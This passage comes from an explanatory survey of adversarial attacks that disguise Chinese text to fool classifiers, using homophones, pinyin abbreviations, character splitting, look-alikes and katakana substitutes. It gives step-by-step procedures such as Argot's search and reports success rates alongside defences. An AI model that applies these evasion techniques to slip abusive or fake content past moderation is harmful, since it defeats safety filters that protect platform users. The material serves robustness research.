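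The targets were a BERT model that classifies shopping reviews as positive or negative and a RoBERTa model that sorts news items into seven topics. Each attack ran on 500 texts per task. Four volunteers rated 30 altered texts from each attack from 1 to 5 for preserved meaning and fluency. The results below include the similarity check.

| Replacement | Reviews: success | Reviews: meaning | Reviews: fluency | News: success | News: meaning | News: fluency |
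|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HowNet synonym | 56.5% | 2.9 | 2.7 | 75.0% | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Language-model suggestion | 48.0% | 3.4 | 3.7 | 75.8% | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Homophone | 49.6% | 4.4 | 4.3 | 86.2% | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| Similar shape | 31.0% | 3.8 | 3.3 | 59.8% | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| All four combined | 87.5% | 3.1 | 2.9 | 98.0% | 3.0 | 3.4 |

On reviews, synonyms had the highest success rate of the four single methods but the lowest ratings for meaning and fluency. On news, synonyms again had the lowest ratings, but homophones succeeded more often and preserved meaning best. A higher success rate therefore doesn't always come with lower quality. Liu and colleagues likewise found that changes of sound and shape worked better than synonyms against the older models that Argot attacked.

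Synonyms preserve meaning worst, even though people choose them to preserve it. *Expanding Scope* attributes this to the models' ability to cope with common synonyms. An attack must change the label to succeed, so it keeps searching until it reaches a distant or unusual synonym. In a news item about a Japanese animation director, for example, 导演 ("director") became 领奏 (the lead player in a musical ensemble). In a review, "disappointing" became 万念俱灰, an idiom for utter despair.

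Homophones avoid this problem because readers can recover the original word from its sound, however different the new character's meaning. In one review that began 不好 ("not good"), the attack replaced 不 (bù, "not") with 部 (bù, "department") and swapped in one other homophone elsewhere in the sentence. Together, these changes moved the model's answer from 99% negative to 89% positive, much as might have happened if 不 had been missing.

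However, the homophone attack needed more changes. In successful attacks, it altered 38% of the text in reviews and 50% in news, compared with 28% and 37% for synonyms. The heavier changes to news may explain why homophones scored lower for fluency on news than on reviews. The ratings come from only four people and 30 texts per attack, so small differences mean little. But the scores for meaning show a large gap between synonyms and homophones, about 1.5 points on reviews and a similar amount on news.

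### Why success rates alone mislead

The success rate depends heavily on how strictly a program checks its output. In *Expanding Scope*, removing the similarity check raised the success rate of synonyms on reviews from 56.5% to 81.2%. Jin and colleagues saw the same effect in English. On short film reviews, TextFooler reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy to 11.5% with its sentence check and 6.2% without it. The unchecked version was stronger by this measure, but it turned "very expressive" faces into "very diction" faces. When two programs use different checks, a difference in their success rates may therefore be due more to the checks than to the replacements.

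Setting the same threshold for every attack doesn't fully solve this. In *Expanding Scope*, the same similarity threshold rejected many altered reviews but evidently almost no altered news texts. Applying it changed every success rate on news by less than half a point, even though the attacks altered more than a third of the text.

The check may also wrongly reject homophones, because a sentence encoder is itself a language model and may fail on them just as the target model does. On reviews, the check cut the success rate of homophones from 74.1% to 49.6%, nearly the same drop as for synonyms, although the volunteers judged that homophones preserved meaning far better. The evidence is incomplete because the volunteers rated only texts that had passed the check.

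Automatic measures of fluency have a similar bias. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Immune-based Sound-Shape Code Substitution for Adversarial Chinese Text Attacks*, ran several attacks on the same Chinese datasets and models. BERT-Attack had the lowest average success rate, 69.1%, compared with 94.7% for Argot and 95.0% for the attack from *Expanding Scope*. But BERT-Attack produced the most fluent text as measured by perplexity, which is lower when a language model assigns the text a higher probability. They attribute this to BERT-Attack's use of a language model to choose likely words. A homophone is an unlikely character in its new position, so it raises perplexity even if a reader sounds it out at once.

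Scores of meaning and fluency miss some of the damage an attack does. *ReinforceBug* (2021) found that TextBugger altered 97.67% of the web addresses in a set of Twitter messages, and argues that TextBugger's success rate is therefore an overestimate, because a broken link no longer serves its purpose. In the same tests, TextBugger changed more than 59% of the words on average, whereas Li, Ji and colleagues had reported 11% or less in all but one of their own tests. The share of words a program changes can evidently vary a great deal with the texts and models used to test it.

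*Evasion Attacks* (2026) concludes from research on English that robustness tests must consider meaning, fluency and the validity of each change as well as the model's label. How much each should count depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who wants a fake review to pass as genuine needs fluent text, because other customers may notice odd wording. Someone who disguises an abusive message only needs the recipient, who may even expect the disguise, to understand it. For that purpose, meaning ratings matter more than fluency ratings, and homophones had the highest meaning ratings in both tasks of *Expanding Scope*.

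## How do homophones, pinyin spellings and abbreviations replace characters?

To alter a text by sound, a program looks up a character's pronunciation and replaces the character with something that keeps all or part of that sound. A homophone can keep the whole syllable with its tone, full pinyin normally drops the tone, and an abbreviation keeps one letter. The counts below are rounded, and the example is again 明天 (míngtiān, "tomorrow").

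| What the text preserves | Example | Possible values for one syllable | Possible values for two syllables |
|---|---|---|---|
| The character | 明天 | 3,500 | 12,250,000 |
| The syllable with its tone | 名天 | 1,300 | 1,690,000 |
| The syllable without its tone | mingtian | 400 | 160,000 |
| The first letter | mt | 23 | 529 |

Real words use only a small fraction of these combinations, and the rest of the sentence also gives a reader context. Even so, the last step loses far more information than the others.

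### Homophone replacement

Yue and colleagues give pseudocode for the program that produced their disguised idioms. It groups a list of characters by pinyin, including tone, then replaces each character in an idiom with a different one chosen at random from the same group. The researchers required substitutes for all four characters, which only 1,098 of the original 2,857 idioms had. An attacker who needs to change only one or two characters has more options.

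Readers must also be able to pronounce the substitute character. Yue and colleagues' pinyin test sampled characters from an official list of 8,105, divided into three tiers. The three students gave the right pinyin for 98% of those from the most common tier, 72% from the second and 46% from the rarest. GPT-4o scored 100%, 99% and 75%. A program that picks rare homophones may therefore confuse readers more than the model, which defeats the purpose of the attack.

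A program can also replace a whole word with another that has the same pronunciation, as Argot does. *What If Chinese Were Latinized?* (Zheng and Zhou, 2026) suggests how often such a word exists. The study built a vocabulary of about 64,000 characters, words and other fragments from Chinese Wikipedia and compared it with a vocabulary built from the same text in pinyin. The spelling gōng shì covers six Chinese entries, including 公式 ("formula"), 公示 ("public notice") and 攻势 ("offensive"). But of the roughly 40,000 Chinese entries with a counterpart in the pinyin vocabulary, 79% shared their spelling with no other entry. For most words, then, a program has to replace single characters and accept a non-word such as 名天.

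A homophone that is a real word is harder for a dictionary check to catch, but its meaning can mislead a reader. Zheng and Zhou used embeddings to measure how far apart homophones are in meaning, on a scale where 0 means identical. The four entries spelled qí shì, which include 骑士 ("knight") and 棋士 ("chess player"), were 0.64 apart on average, almost as far as random pairs from the vocabulary (0.65). The average over all groups of homophones was lower, at 0.40. Some groups contain closely related words, such as 他的 ("his") and 她的 ("her").

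### Near-homophones

A Mandarin syllable has up to three parts: the initial (the opening consonant), the final (the rest of the syllable) and the tone. 告 (gào, "tell") differs from 高 (gāo, "tall") only in tone, 猫 (māo, "cat") only in the initial, and 歌 (gē, "song") only in the final. Programs that accept near-homophones usually allow a difference in one part.

Ignoring tone gives a program many more characters to choose from. In a speech recognition study, *Decoupling recognition and transcription in Mandarin ASR*, Yuan, Cai and colleagues (2021) counted the characters that each syllable stood for in 90 million sentences. A syllable stood for 7.7 characters on average with its tone and 23.8 without it. These figures are higher than the earlier ones for common characters because they include every character in the sentences. Without tones, only 3.7% of syllables had a single character and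 therefore no possible substitute, compared with 16.9% with tones.

Ignoring tone also gives a program more whole words to exchange. Zheng and Zhou drew 1,000 pairs of words with the same toneless pinyin spelling, and only 229 of the pairs also had the same tones. The other 771 differed only in tone, including 车站 (chēzhàn, "station") and 车展 (chēzhǎn, "car show").

Argot adds two kinds of near-homophone, based on sounds that people often confuse. One swaps the endings an and ang, in and ing, or en and eng, so that 民 (mín, "people") can become 名 (míng, "name"). The other swaps z and zh, c and ch, or s and sh, so that 三 (sān, "three") can become 山 (shān, "mountain"). Many native speakers, especially in southern China, pronounce some of these pairs alike. Liu and colleagues expect readers to cope with these replacements as they do with other typing errors.

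Models may find some of these differences harder than others. In another test by Yue and colleagues, models had to pick which of four words sounded most like a given word. Models that wrote out their reasoning did well when the right answer differed from the given word only in tone, because they could compare the two spellings part by part. A different initial was more likely to mislead them. The test used ordinary words, but if the same holds for disguised text, 山 would be harder to trace back to 三 than a character that differs only in tone.

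### Characters with several readings

Looking up a character's sound is harder when the character has more than one pronunciation. For example, 行 is xíng when it means "to walk" but háng in 银行 (yínháng, "bank"). A program that always takes the first reading might replace 行 with 形 (xíng, "shape"), producing 银形, which no longer sounds like the word for "bank".

To avoid ambiguity, Yue and colleagues built their list of substitutes only from characters with a single reading, which excluded 2,760 of the 8,105 characters, about a third. Zheng and Zhou kept characters with multiple readings and segmented the text first, so that the conversion software could use the surrounding word to choose a reading. They caution that some segmentation and pronunciation errors may remain.

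Sources disagree about how many characters have several readings. *Character-level Adversarial Samples Generation Approach for Chinese Text Classification* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a list of 614 such characters, with 1,337 readings in total. Of these characters, 91 have three or more readings. The software that Yue and colleagues used presumably also counts many rare readings.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues turn the ambiguity itself into an attack, called PGAS. It has four steps:

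1. Build a dictionary that lists each character's readings and the meanings that go with them. To match the two, the researchers calculate how much more often a reading x and a meaning y occur together than they would by chance: log₂[p(x, y) / (p(x)p(y))]. A score of 0 means that they are unrelated.
2. Find the characters in a review that have several readings, and rank them by how far the classifier's score changes when each is deleted.
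3. Assign the important characters a different reading, along with its meaning.
4. If several other readings are available, choose the one whose embedding is furthest from the original.

In tests on 11 sentiment classifiers, using hotel reviews, Weibo posts and product reviews, PGAS lowered accuracy by 12 to 29 points, compared with 4 to 17 points for an earlier method based on homophones. On hotel reviews, for instance, one classifier's accuracy fell from 83.2% to 62.2% with PGAS and to 76.3% with the earlier method.

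Zhang, Wu and colleagues state that they did not change any written character, so these results do not mean that PGAS is a stronger way to disguise text. In 银行, for example, PGAS changes only the label attached to 行, from háng to xíng. An ordinary tokenizer gives 行 the same number whatever its reading, so the model would receive the same input as before. PGAS needs a model that has a separate embedding for each reading, and the researchers labelled the readings in their data by hand. Someone who posts a message can choose its characters but has no control over these labels.

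PGAS also scored high on quality because its texts have no changed characters. On a measure of how far each text had moved from the original, all 2,000 PGAS texts fell into the closest of five bands, while most texts from the other methods fell outside it. The experiment is more useful as a warning about models that receive pinyin as extra input. Software has to choose a reading for each character, and a wrong choice could mislead the classifier.

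### Full-pinyin replacement

Full-pinyin replacement needs no list of substitutes because the program writes out the syllable, so it works even for 丢 (diū, "to lose"), which has no common homophones. The reader loses the character and usually the tone, but does not see a wrong character in its place. A homophone with the wrong tone gives the reader the same toneless syllable plus a misleading meaning. This may be why Yang and colleagues' annotators found full pinyin slightly easier to read than homophones.

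If the program leaves no spaces, the reader also has to find where each syllable ends. *Exploring and Adapting Chinese GPT to Pinyin Input Method* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "jianshi", which could be "jian shi", as in 见识 ("experience"), or "ji an shi", as in 集安市 (the city of Ji'an). This is a minor obstacle for software, which can divide pinyin into syllables with 98% accuracy, according to Tan and colleagues.

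A greater difficulty is that one spelling can stand for many strings of characters. Yuan and colleagues counted these strings for sequences of one to six syllables.

| Syllables in a row | Average number of character strings, with tones | Average number, without tones | Share with only one string, without tones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.68 | 23.83 | 3.7% |
| 2 | 4.71 | 28.19 | 6.0% |
| 3 | 1.50 | 3.64 | 43.6% |
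| 4 | 1.11 | 1.39 | 79.5% |
| 6 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 97.6% |

Toneless pinyin is most ambiguous when it has two syllables, as many Chinese words do. Each pair of syllables stood for 28 different strings on average, but one stood for 1,380. The count includes any two adjacent characters, so many of these strings are not words. In Zheng and Zhou's vocabulary, "qi shi" without tones covers 13 entries, and "gong shi" covers 11.

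The figures for longer sequences probably make pinyin look less ambiguous than it is. Long sequences rarely recur, and one that appears only once in the data is matched to only one string of characters, even if it could also stand for others. A better test is to convert whole sentences back into characters. Yuan and colleagues trained a model to do this and tested it on 14,000 new sentences. It got 1.2% of characters wrong with tones and 3.6% without them, so context was usually enough to identify the right character even without tones.

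Zheng and Zhou trained small language models on Wikipedia text written either in characters or in pinyin with tones. Each model then had to choose between the word that appeared in a sentence and another with the same pinyin spelling, ignoring tones. Excluding pairs whose tones also matched, the character model was right 96.1% of the time and the pinyin model 88.9%. When the wrong word was random and sounded different, the character model was right 98.6% of the time and the pinyin model 93.9%, so similar sounds explain only part of the gap.

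Once a word is written in Latin letters, an attacker can alter it again with the methods used on English, such as changing "kebi" to "keb1". Pinyin has only about 400 valid syllables, so many of these changes produce an invalid syllable that a simple check could flag. The check would not catch others, such as deleting the g from "mingtian" ("tomorrow"), because the result, "mintian", no longer spells the word but still consists of two valid syllables.

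### Pinyin abbreviation

How much an abbreviation loses follows from a short calculation. With about 400 toneless syllables, there are 400 × 400 = 160,000 ordered pairs. No pinyin syllable starts with i, u or v, which leaves 23 possible first letters and 23 × 23 = 529 two-letter abbreviations. On average, each abbreviation therefore covers

160,000 / 529 ≈ 302

pairs of syllables. Every further letter multiplies the number by about 17, so a three-letter abbreviation covers some 5,300 combinations.

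Individual abbreviations can differ greatly from the average. Only two syllables start with o, "o" and "ou", while more than thirty start with s, so the abbreviation "oo" covers four pairs and "ss" covers more than a thousand. Most pairs of syllables form no real word, while a few, such as "gong shi", form many.

Abbreviations also shorten the initials zh, ch and sh to z, c and s, so 生日 (shēngrì, "birthday") becomes "sr" rather than "shr". If writers kept these three initials whole, there would be 26 possible beginnings instead of 23, and a two-part abbreviation would match about 237 syllable pairs on average. Dropping the h raises that average by more than a quarter, which makes abbreviations more ambiguous.

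Abbreviating ordinary words to their pinyin initials can make them ambiguous. The letters "mt" can stand for 明天 ("tomorrow"), but *CNMBERT* (Feng and Cao, 2024) also lists 媒体 (méitǐ, "media"), 模特 (mótè, "model") and 木头 (mùtou, "wood") as possible readings. Longer abbreviations can be ambiguous too. Tan and colleagues give the example "lbyyds". After "I have time next week, except", it stands for 礼拜一有点事 ("I have something on Monday"). After "The boss solved my problem", it stands for 老板永远滴神, which praises the boss as the greatest of all time.

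Adding one symbol per syllable can preserve much more information. One entry in *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* replaced every character with two symbols, the first for the initial and the second a digit that roughly indicates tone and syllable length. A model trained only on this code came third overall. It had two advantages over a model processing "mt" in otherwise normal text. The digit multiplies the number of possible values by up to ten, and the code was used throughout the model's training.

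### Established and new abbreviations

The "yyds" in "lbyyds" is an established abbreviation that Chinese internet users write for 永远滴神 (yǒngyuǎn dī shén, "forever a god"), in which 滴 is a playful respelling of the particle 的. Readers recognise such abbreviations as whole units, much as English speakers recognise "lol", without decoding each letter. A model trained on enough examples of "yyds" can also memorise its meaning. Other common forms are "bhys" for 不好意思 ("sorry"), "plq" for 评论区 ("comment section") and "nsdd" for 你说得对 ("you're right").

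A new abbreviation won't have appeared in a model's training data, so the model has to infer the word from the letters and the context. One of Feng and Cao's examples is "I fq music", with a heavy academic workload given as the reason. The obvious reading is 放弃 (fàngqì, "gave up"). GPT-4o instead suggested 发起 (fāqǐ, "initiated"), which fits the letters but makes little sense.

A test that mixes established and new abbreviations can overstate how well a model decodes abbreviations. *Reasoning or Memorization* (2026) tested models on a related task using xiehouyu, two-part Chinese sayings in which the second part answers a riddle set by the first. On average, the leading Chinese models scored 23.6 points lower on new sayings than on existing ones. For models trained mainly on English, the gap was under 10 points. The Chinese models' training data probably included many of the existing sayings,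 and it may also have included more of the established abbreviations.

Models cannot always decode even common abbreviations. Feng and Cao show the top three guesses for "nsdd" (你说得对, "you're right") from two language models, their own CNMBERT and a version of Qwen2.5 that they had trained to decode abbreviations. Neither model found the correct phrase. Qwen2.5's first guess was 不太确定 ("not sure"), whose initials are "btqd" rather than "nsdd".

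Ordinary Chinese contractions do not count as perturbations, because they are part of standard written Chinese. For example, 北大 (Běidà) is the everyday short form of 北京大学 (Běijīng Dàxué, "Peking University"). It keeps two of the four characters, whereas a pinyin abbreviation of the full name would be "bjdx". The contraction appears in newspapers and dictionaries, and nobody uses it to disguise anything. Contractions can still be ambiguous, since 人大 may mean either Renmin University or the National People's Congress.

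### Decoding abbreviated pinyin

The best evidence on how much information an abbreviation preserves comes from software for typing Chinese, which converts letters into characters. Tan and colleagues adapted a GPT-style model to this task. The model predicts one character at a time from the preceding text, limited to characters that match the typed pinyin or its first letter. They tested it on 270,000 examples from 15 subject areas and counted an answer as correct only if every character was right.

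The model's first answer was correct 80.2% of the time with full pinyin, but only 26.9% of the time with abbreviations. With abbreviations, the correct answer was among the first ten in only 37.0% of cases. In further training, Tan and colleagues gave the model all the letters in advance and taught it to choose between characters that match the same letters. This raised the accuracy of the first answer only slightly, to 27.8%, but the correct answer was now among the first ten in 44.2% of cases.

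These averages include very hard cases, such as ten or more abbreviated words in a row with almost no text before them. Accuracy depends heavily on the amount of context and the length of the abbreviation, as the improved model's first answers show.

| Words before the abbreviation | 1–3 words to decode | 4–9 words to decode | 10 or more words to decode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 31.7% | 15.2% | 5.6% |
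| 4–9 | 50.8% | 26.4% | 10.2% |
| 10 or more | 59.9% | 35.0% | 14.9% |

Someone who disguises a message usually abbreviates a word or two and leaves the rest readable, so the left-hand column is the most relevant. With at least ten words of context, the model's first answer was right 60% of the time, and the right answer was among its first ten 83% of the time. The first answer was also right more often for medical texts (34.8%), which use many set phrases, than for texts about culture (22.1%).

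Exact matching is strict because several answers may fit an abbreviation. In one example about the Chinese team at an event, "jsdcbg" stood for 竞赛的承办国 ("host country of the contest"). The model's first answer was 决赛的承办国 ("host country of the finals"), which fits both the letters and the sentence. A human reader might have chosen it too. Exact-match scores therefore underestimate how often the model finds a sensible reading, though that reading may not be the one the writer intended.

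Typing software can use only the text before an abbreviation, whereas a moderation system can use the text on both sides. Feng and Cao designed CNMBERT for the second case. It builds on BERT, which marks every gap in its training sentences with the same symbol. CNMBERT has a different symbol for each letter, so it marks a gap for 明 with the symbol for m, the first letter of the character's pinyin, "ming".

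Feng and Cao replaced one word in each of 10,373 sentences with its initials. CNMBERT's first answer was correct for 51.9% of them and GPT-4o's for 37.1%. CNMBERT did better on words of one syllable (64.8%) than on longer ones (45.6%), for which it had to get several characters right. Feng and Cao had checked the sentences by hand to exclude words that became too ambiguous when abbreviated, so accuracy on unfiltered text would probably be lower.

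Adding the first letters nearly doubled the share of words the model recovered. A version given only the number of missing characters found the right word 26.7% of the time, and the first letters raised this to 49.7%.

Both studies probably understate what current models can do. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and neither study tested a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, an approach that helped considerably with homophones. But both studies specified which letters to decode, whereas a model reading an ordinary post must first recognize that "mt" is an abbreviated Chinese word and not, say, a product code or an English abbreviation.

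## How does splitting a character into its parts work?

Character splitting keeps some of a character's shape but gives up its sound, unlike homophones, pinyin and abbreviations, which keep some of the sound. For example, 明 (míng, "bright") can be written as 日月, which still looks much like 明 but is pronounced "rì yuè". Chinese speakers also split characters in conversation, because many characters sound the same. Someone called Zhāng may explain that the surname is 弓长张, the Zhāng made of 弓 and 长, not 立早章, a different surname with the same pronunciation.

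### How characters are put together

A printed Chinese character fills a square of the same size however many components it has. A line of text can only place characters one after another, so splitting a character puts its components in a row, whatever their original arrangement.

| Layout | Character | Parts in a row | What the reader has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 加 (jiā, "add") | 力口 | Push the parts together |
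| Top to bottom | 思 (sī, "think") | 田心 | Put 田 on top of 心 |
| Partly enclosed | 问 (wèn, "ask") | 门口 | Move 口 inside 门 |
| Fully enclosed | 国 (guó, "country") | 囗玉 | Move 玉 inside 囗 |
| Overlaid | 巫 (wū, "shaman") | 工人人 | Place a 人 on each side of the upright in 工 |
| Single component | 人 (rén, "person") | none | |

Left-right characters are the best suited to splitting because their parts only become wider. In vertical text, top-bottom characters would work better.

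The program Argot splits only left-right and partly enclosed characters, which Liu and colleagues expect to cause less confusion than other layouts. The character 问 suggests that this rule is too broad. Its parts, 门口, form the everyday word for "doorway", so a reader may not notice that they belong together as one character.

Many characters can be split at more than one level. 树 (shù, "tree") first divides into 木 and 对, and 对 then divides into 又 and 寸. *漢字構形資料庫的研發與應用* (鄧, 2009) describes a database of character structures at Academia Sinica in Taiwan that records every level. Its example is 醫 ("medicine"), the traditional form of 医, which has components at four levels. A program that splits characters has to choose a level, since 木对 and 木又寸 are both correct splits of 树.

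Splitting characters as far as possible makes a text hard to read. Wang and colleagues, who built SinoGlyphBench, illustrate this with the idiom 小肚鸡肠 ("narrow-minded"). Splitting 肚 and 鸡 produces 小月土又鸟肠, which they consider readable. Also splitting 肠 into 月 and smaller fragments makes the idiom hard to identify, so they discarded such splits.

### From dictionary to altered text

Several of these programs rely on an open dictionary called chaizi, which means "splitting characters". The project's ecosyste.ms catalogue entry, *漢語拆字字典*, dates it to September 2015 and lists its latest update as January 2023. Su and colleagues count 17,803 ways of splitting characters in the dictionary. Kong's *Hanzi Chaizi* (2018), a software library built on the same data, covers more than 20,000 characters.

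A program can turn dictionary entries into altered text in four steps:

1. Look up the character. For 名 (míng, "name"), Kong's library returns 夕 and 口.
2. Check the parts. Su and colleagues split a character into exactly two parts, each of which must be a valid character or look like one. This rules out 木又寸 for 树 but allows 木对.
3. Check the layout. 名 has 夕 above 口, so a program with Argot's rule would leave it alone.
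4. Write the parts in place of the original character.

The third step needs extra information because Kong's library lists a character's parts without their layout. Unicode, the standard that gives every character its computer code, includes symbols that describe layouts. In this notation, 明 is ⿰日月 and 名 is ⿱夕口, so a program can keep 明 and reject 名.

A character with a single component, such as 人, has no parts that a reader would recognize. But it is not always clear whether a character can be split. Su and colleagues split 比 into 匕匕, although its left half only resembles 匕. Yang and colleagues treat 比 as too simple to split and replace it with the look-alike 此.

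Components that cannot stand alone may still have a Unicode code point. Nobody uses 礻, the left side of 神 (shén, "spirit"), as a word, but Yang and colleagues can type it and write 神 as 礻申. 礻 therefore meets a requirement that parts "exist as characters" if this means that a computer can display them, but not if it means that people use them as characters. The second reading also excludes the left sides of many common characters, including 河 ("river") and 他 ("he").

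Some parts don't have a standard code. Kong's example is the bottom of 衣 ("clothes"), which also appears in 农 ("farming"), 表 ("watch") and 囊 ("bag"). The library returns a code for it from a range that Unicode leaves free for private use. Software without a matching font will typically show an empty box. A program can skip characters with such parts, look for a different split or use a symbol that resembles the missing part.

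Argot, first presented in 2020, was among the earliest programs to split Chinese characters automatically. It relied less on splitting than on changes of sound, shape and character order, probably partly because many words contain no character that passes the layout check. Su and colleagues also cite WordChange, which Nuo and colleagues presented in 2020, as an attack that adds noise to characters or pinyin.

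### Reading a split sentence

Splitting 树 in the constructed sentence 公园里的树很高 ("The trees in the park are tall") produces 公园里的木又寸很高. Only one of the seven original characters has changed, so the perturbation rate is usually counted as 14%. But three of the nine characters in the resulting sentence, or a third, are new, so the usual count understates how much splitting changes the text.

Each part also has its own sound and meaning. 木 (mù) means "wood", 又 (yòu) means "again" and 寸 (cùn) means "inch". 木 at least hints at the meaning of 树 ("tree"), since it appears in the characters for many trees. Other parts are misleading. 月 means "moon" on its own, but on the left of 肚 ("belly") it is a form of the character for "flesh".

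The reader then has to work out which parts belong together. In a row of n characters, each of the n − 1 gaps between neighbours can be closed or left open, so there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways to group them. The three characters 木又寸 have four possible groupings, all made up of real characters.

| Grouping | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 木 / 又 / 寸 | 木又寸 | "wood", "again", "inch" |
| 木又 / 寸 | 权寸 | "power", "inch" |
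| 木 / 又寸 | 木对 | "wood", "correct" |
| 木又寸 | 树 | "tree" |

Only 树 makes sense in a sentence about something tall in a park. The nine characters in the sentence can be grouped in 256 ways, but most of these would require characters that do not exist. A fluent reader probably notices that 木又寸 makes no sense and tries joining only those three characters.

Even readers who group the parts correctly may not know which character the writer meant, because the same parts can be arranged in more than one way. 口贝 could stand for 呗 ("to chant"), with the parts side by side, or for 员 ("member"), with one above the other. A program that splits only left-right characters would never produce 口贝 from 员, but people reading its output do not know that rule.

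A split character could stand for more characters when a part is missing. g0v's *零時字引*, a tool for finding characters by their components, returns only 明 for 日月 in an ordinary search. A deeper search also finds 盟 ("alliance") and 萌 ("to sprout"), which contain 明 along with another component. A reader who sees 日月 can normally rule out these two because the extra component would also be written, but not if the writer has dropped it.

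Yang and colleagues count dropping a component as a similar-shape change. They shorten 池 to 也 in a sentence about a pond, 也塘里的水很清 ("The water in the pond is very clear"). 也 is a word meaning "also", and it is also the right side of 池, 地 ("ground"), 他 ("he") and 她 ("she"). The reader can tell that 池 is meant from the next character, 塘, because 池塘 is the usual word for "pond". Without that context, several characters would be plausible.

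Shared components can also mislead a model. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a sentence that compares someone to a monkey, with 猴 ("monkey") split into 犭侯. The model read this as 狗 ("dog"), which has the same left side. It also misread part of the split word for "discriminate" as an offensive term that shares a component with it. The model still labelled the sentence toxic, as the human judges did, so checking only the label would have missed both mistakes.

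### Replacing a character with a look-alike

Similar-shape replacement also relies on the reader recognizing a character by its shape, but it swaps one character for another, so the text stays the same length and the reader has no parts to join. A split keeps all the original parts, whereas a look-alike may have a wrong or missing part.

Su and colleagues take look-alikes from a ready-made table in the Kanji Database Project. Argot searches for its own, using the components in the chaizi dictionary. Liu and colleagues give the example of 很 ("very"), which the program replaces with 狠 ("ruthless"). The procedure works as follows:

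1. Decompose 很 into its components, 彳 and 艮.
2. Try replacing each component with every other component in a list, deleting each component, and adding each component from the list. Replacing 彳 with 犭 makes 狠, replacing it with 木 makes 根 ("root"), and deleting it leaves 艮.
3. Discard every combination that does not form a real character.
4. Compare pictures of the remaining characters with a picture of 很, and keep the most similar one.

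If a character has k components and the list contains n, the second step tries k(n − 1) replacements, k deletions and n additions. This comes to (k + 1)n combinations, or 3n for a character with two components such as 很. The third step is essential because most of these combinations are not characters and have no code, so they cannot be typed.

The fourth step uses a siamese network, which is two copies of an image-recognition network with the same parameters, θ. One copy receives a picture I₁ of the original character and the other a picture I₂ of a candidate. Each turns its picture into a list of numbers that describe its visual features, written g(I₁; θ) and g(I₂; θ). Because the copies share parameters, any difference between the lists comes from the pictures. The program measures the distance between the lists and converts it into a similarity score between 0 and 1. The network learned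 visual similarity from the 16,008 pairs of look-alikes mentioned earlier.

Ranking by appearance should give more readable results than the method in *Expanding Scope*, which picks at random from the characters that share a component. 根 and 狠 both share 艮 with 很, but the left side of 根 looks quite different from that of 很. Argot always keeps the highest-scoring candidate, so it generates the same substitute for 很 every time, and a defender could list the substitutes in advance.

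The search misses some of the closest look-alikes. 土 ("earth") and 士 ("scholar") differ only in which horizontal stroke is longer, so replacing, deleting or adding a component can't turn one into the other. A table of similar characters can include such pairs.

Liu and colleagues expect readers to cope with look-alikes partly because many people type with Wubi, an input method based on components and shapes. Familiarity with Wubi can explain only part of the effect, since they also describe pinyin as the dominant way to type Chinese.

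Argot changed 很不错 ("very good") to 狠不错 in a product review, which turned a classifier's answer from positive to negative. Readers can recover the original word from its sound as well as its shape, because 很 and 狠 are both pronounced hěn. Such overlaps are common because characters that share a phonetic component tend to look alike as well as sound alike.

The same overlap appears in *Multimodal adversarial example generation method for Chinese text classification* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Its program also ranks look-alikes with an image network. It combines them with changes of sound and meaning, and succeeded in 33.2% to 65.8% of attacks on BERT and RoBERTa models. In a headline about an influenza case in Hong Kong, Wang and colleagues changed 确诊 (quèzhěn, "to confirm a diagnosis") to 确珍 (quèzhēn) and altered the name of the city, and the classifier then moved the headline from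 politics to technology. 诊 and 珍 look similar and differ in sound only by tone. Success rates for similar-shape replacement therefore include some changes that are also homophones or near-homophones, so they do not show how well shape works alone.

### Borrowing symbols from other scripts

Cross-script substitution replaces a character's components with symbols from another writing system. For example, Wang and colleagues write 加 ("add") as カロ instead of 力口. カ and ロ belong to katakana, a Japanese script. They look like Chinese components because katakana developed from parts of Chinese characters. カ comes from the left side of 加 itself.

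Japanese kana can stand in for components that are awkward to write alone. In SinoGlyphBench, ミ replaces the three dots on the left of 沐 ("to wash"), which becomes ミホ. Similarly, イ closely matches the middle of 咐 ("to instruct"), which becomes ロイす. A writer can also mix scripts within one character, as when 滩 ("beach") becomes ミヌ隹, whose last part is still Chinese.

The katakana カロ look nearly identical to the Chinese characters 力口, but a computer encodes them as different symbols. Even if a model has learned that 力 means "strength" and 口 means "mouth", it receives neither token when given カロ and may treat the text as Japanese. Such cross-script forms are not necessarily harder for people, since SinoGlyphBench's annotators usually preferred them to ordinary splits when they compared the two.

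Attackers don't have to find all these look-alikes themselves. The Unicode Consortium publishes lists of confusable characters to help software detect deception, such as a web address in which a Cyrillic "а" replaces the Latin "a". Its security standard assigns characters that look alike a common representative, called a prototype. In simplified form, replacing every character in a text X with its prototype gives a skeleton, s(X), and two texts X and Y are confusable if

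s(X) = s(Y).

Su and colleagues use a Unicode list in the opposite direction, to disguise a character by replacing it with a random look-alike. They do this to letters, digits and punctuation as well as Chinese characters, and can do it on top of another change, as in "keb1".

A defender can use the lists to undo some of these substitutions, but only symbol by symbol. Turning カ into 力 and ロ into 口 gives 力口, which the defender still has to join to get 加. Replacing every カロ with 加 would wrongly change カロリー, the Japanese word for "calorie".

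## How does an attack choose what to change, and how often does it succeed?

Even a short text has too many altered versions for a program to test them all. If a program can leave each word alone or change it in one of five ways, a 50-word text has 6⁵⁰ versions, or about 8 × 10³⁸. An attack therefore needs a search method that can find a version with few changes that the target model gets wrong, using only a few hundred or a few thousand attempts.

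### Argot's search

Argot makes one change at a time and keeps the one that misleads the target model most. Zhang and colleagues described a black-box version in 2020, and Liu and colleagues later added a white-box version. The black-box search has five steps:

1. Segment the text into words with Jieba.
2. Submit the text to the target model and record its confidence in each label.
3. Rank the words by importance as the English programs do, deleting each in turn and submitting the shortened text.
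4. Go through the important words in order. For each one, submit five altered texts, which replace the word by sound, replace a character with a look-alike, split a character, use a synonym, or swap the word's characters.
5. Stop as soon as an altered text succeeds. If none does, keep the best one and repeat step 4 from there.

What counts as "best" depends on the attacker's goal. Let f_y(x) be the model's confidence in label y for the text x. In an untargeted attack, the score of an altered text x′ is the fall in confidence in the original label:

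f_y(x) − f_y(x′).

In a targeted attack, it is the rise in confidence in the label s that the attacker wants:

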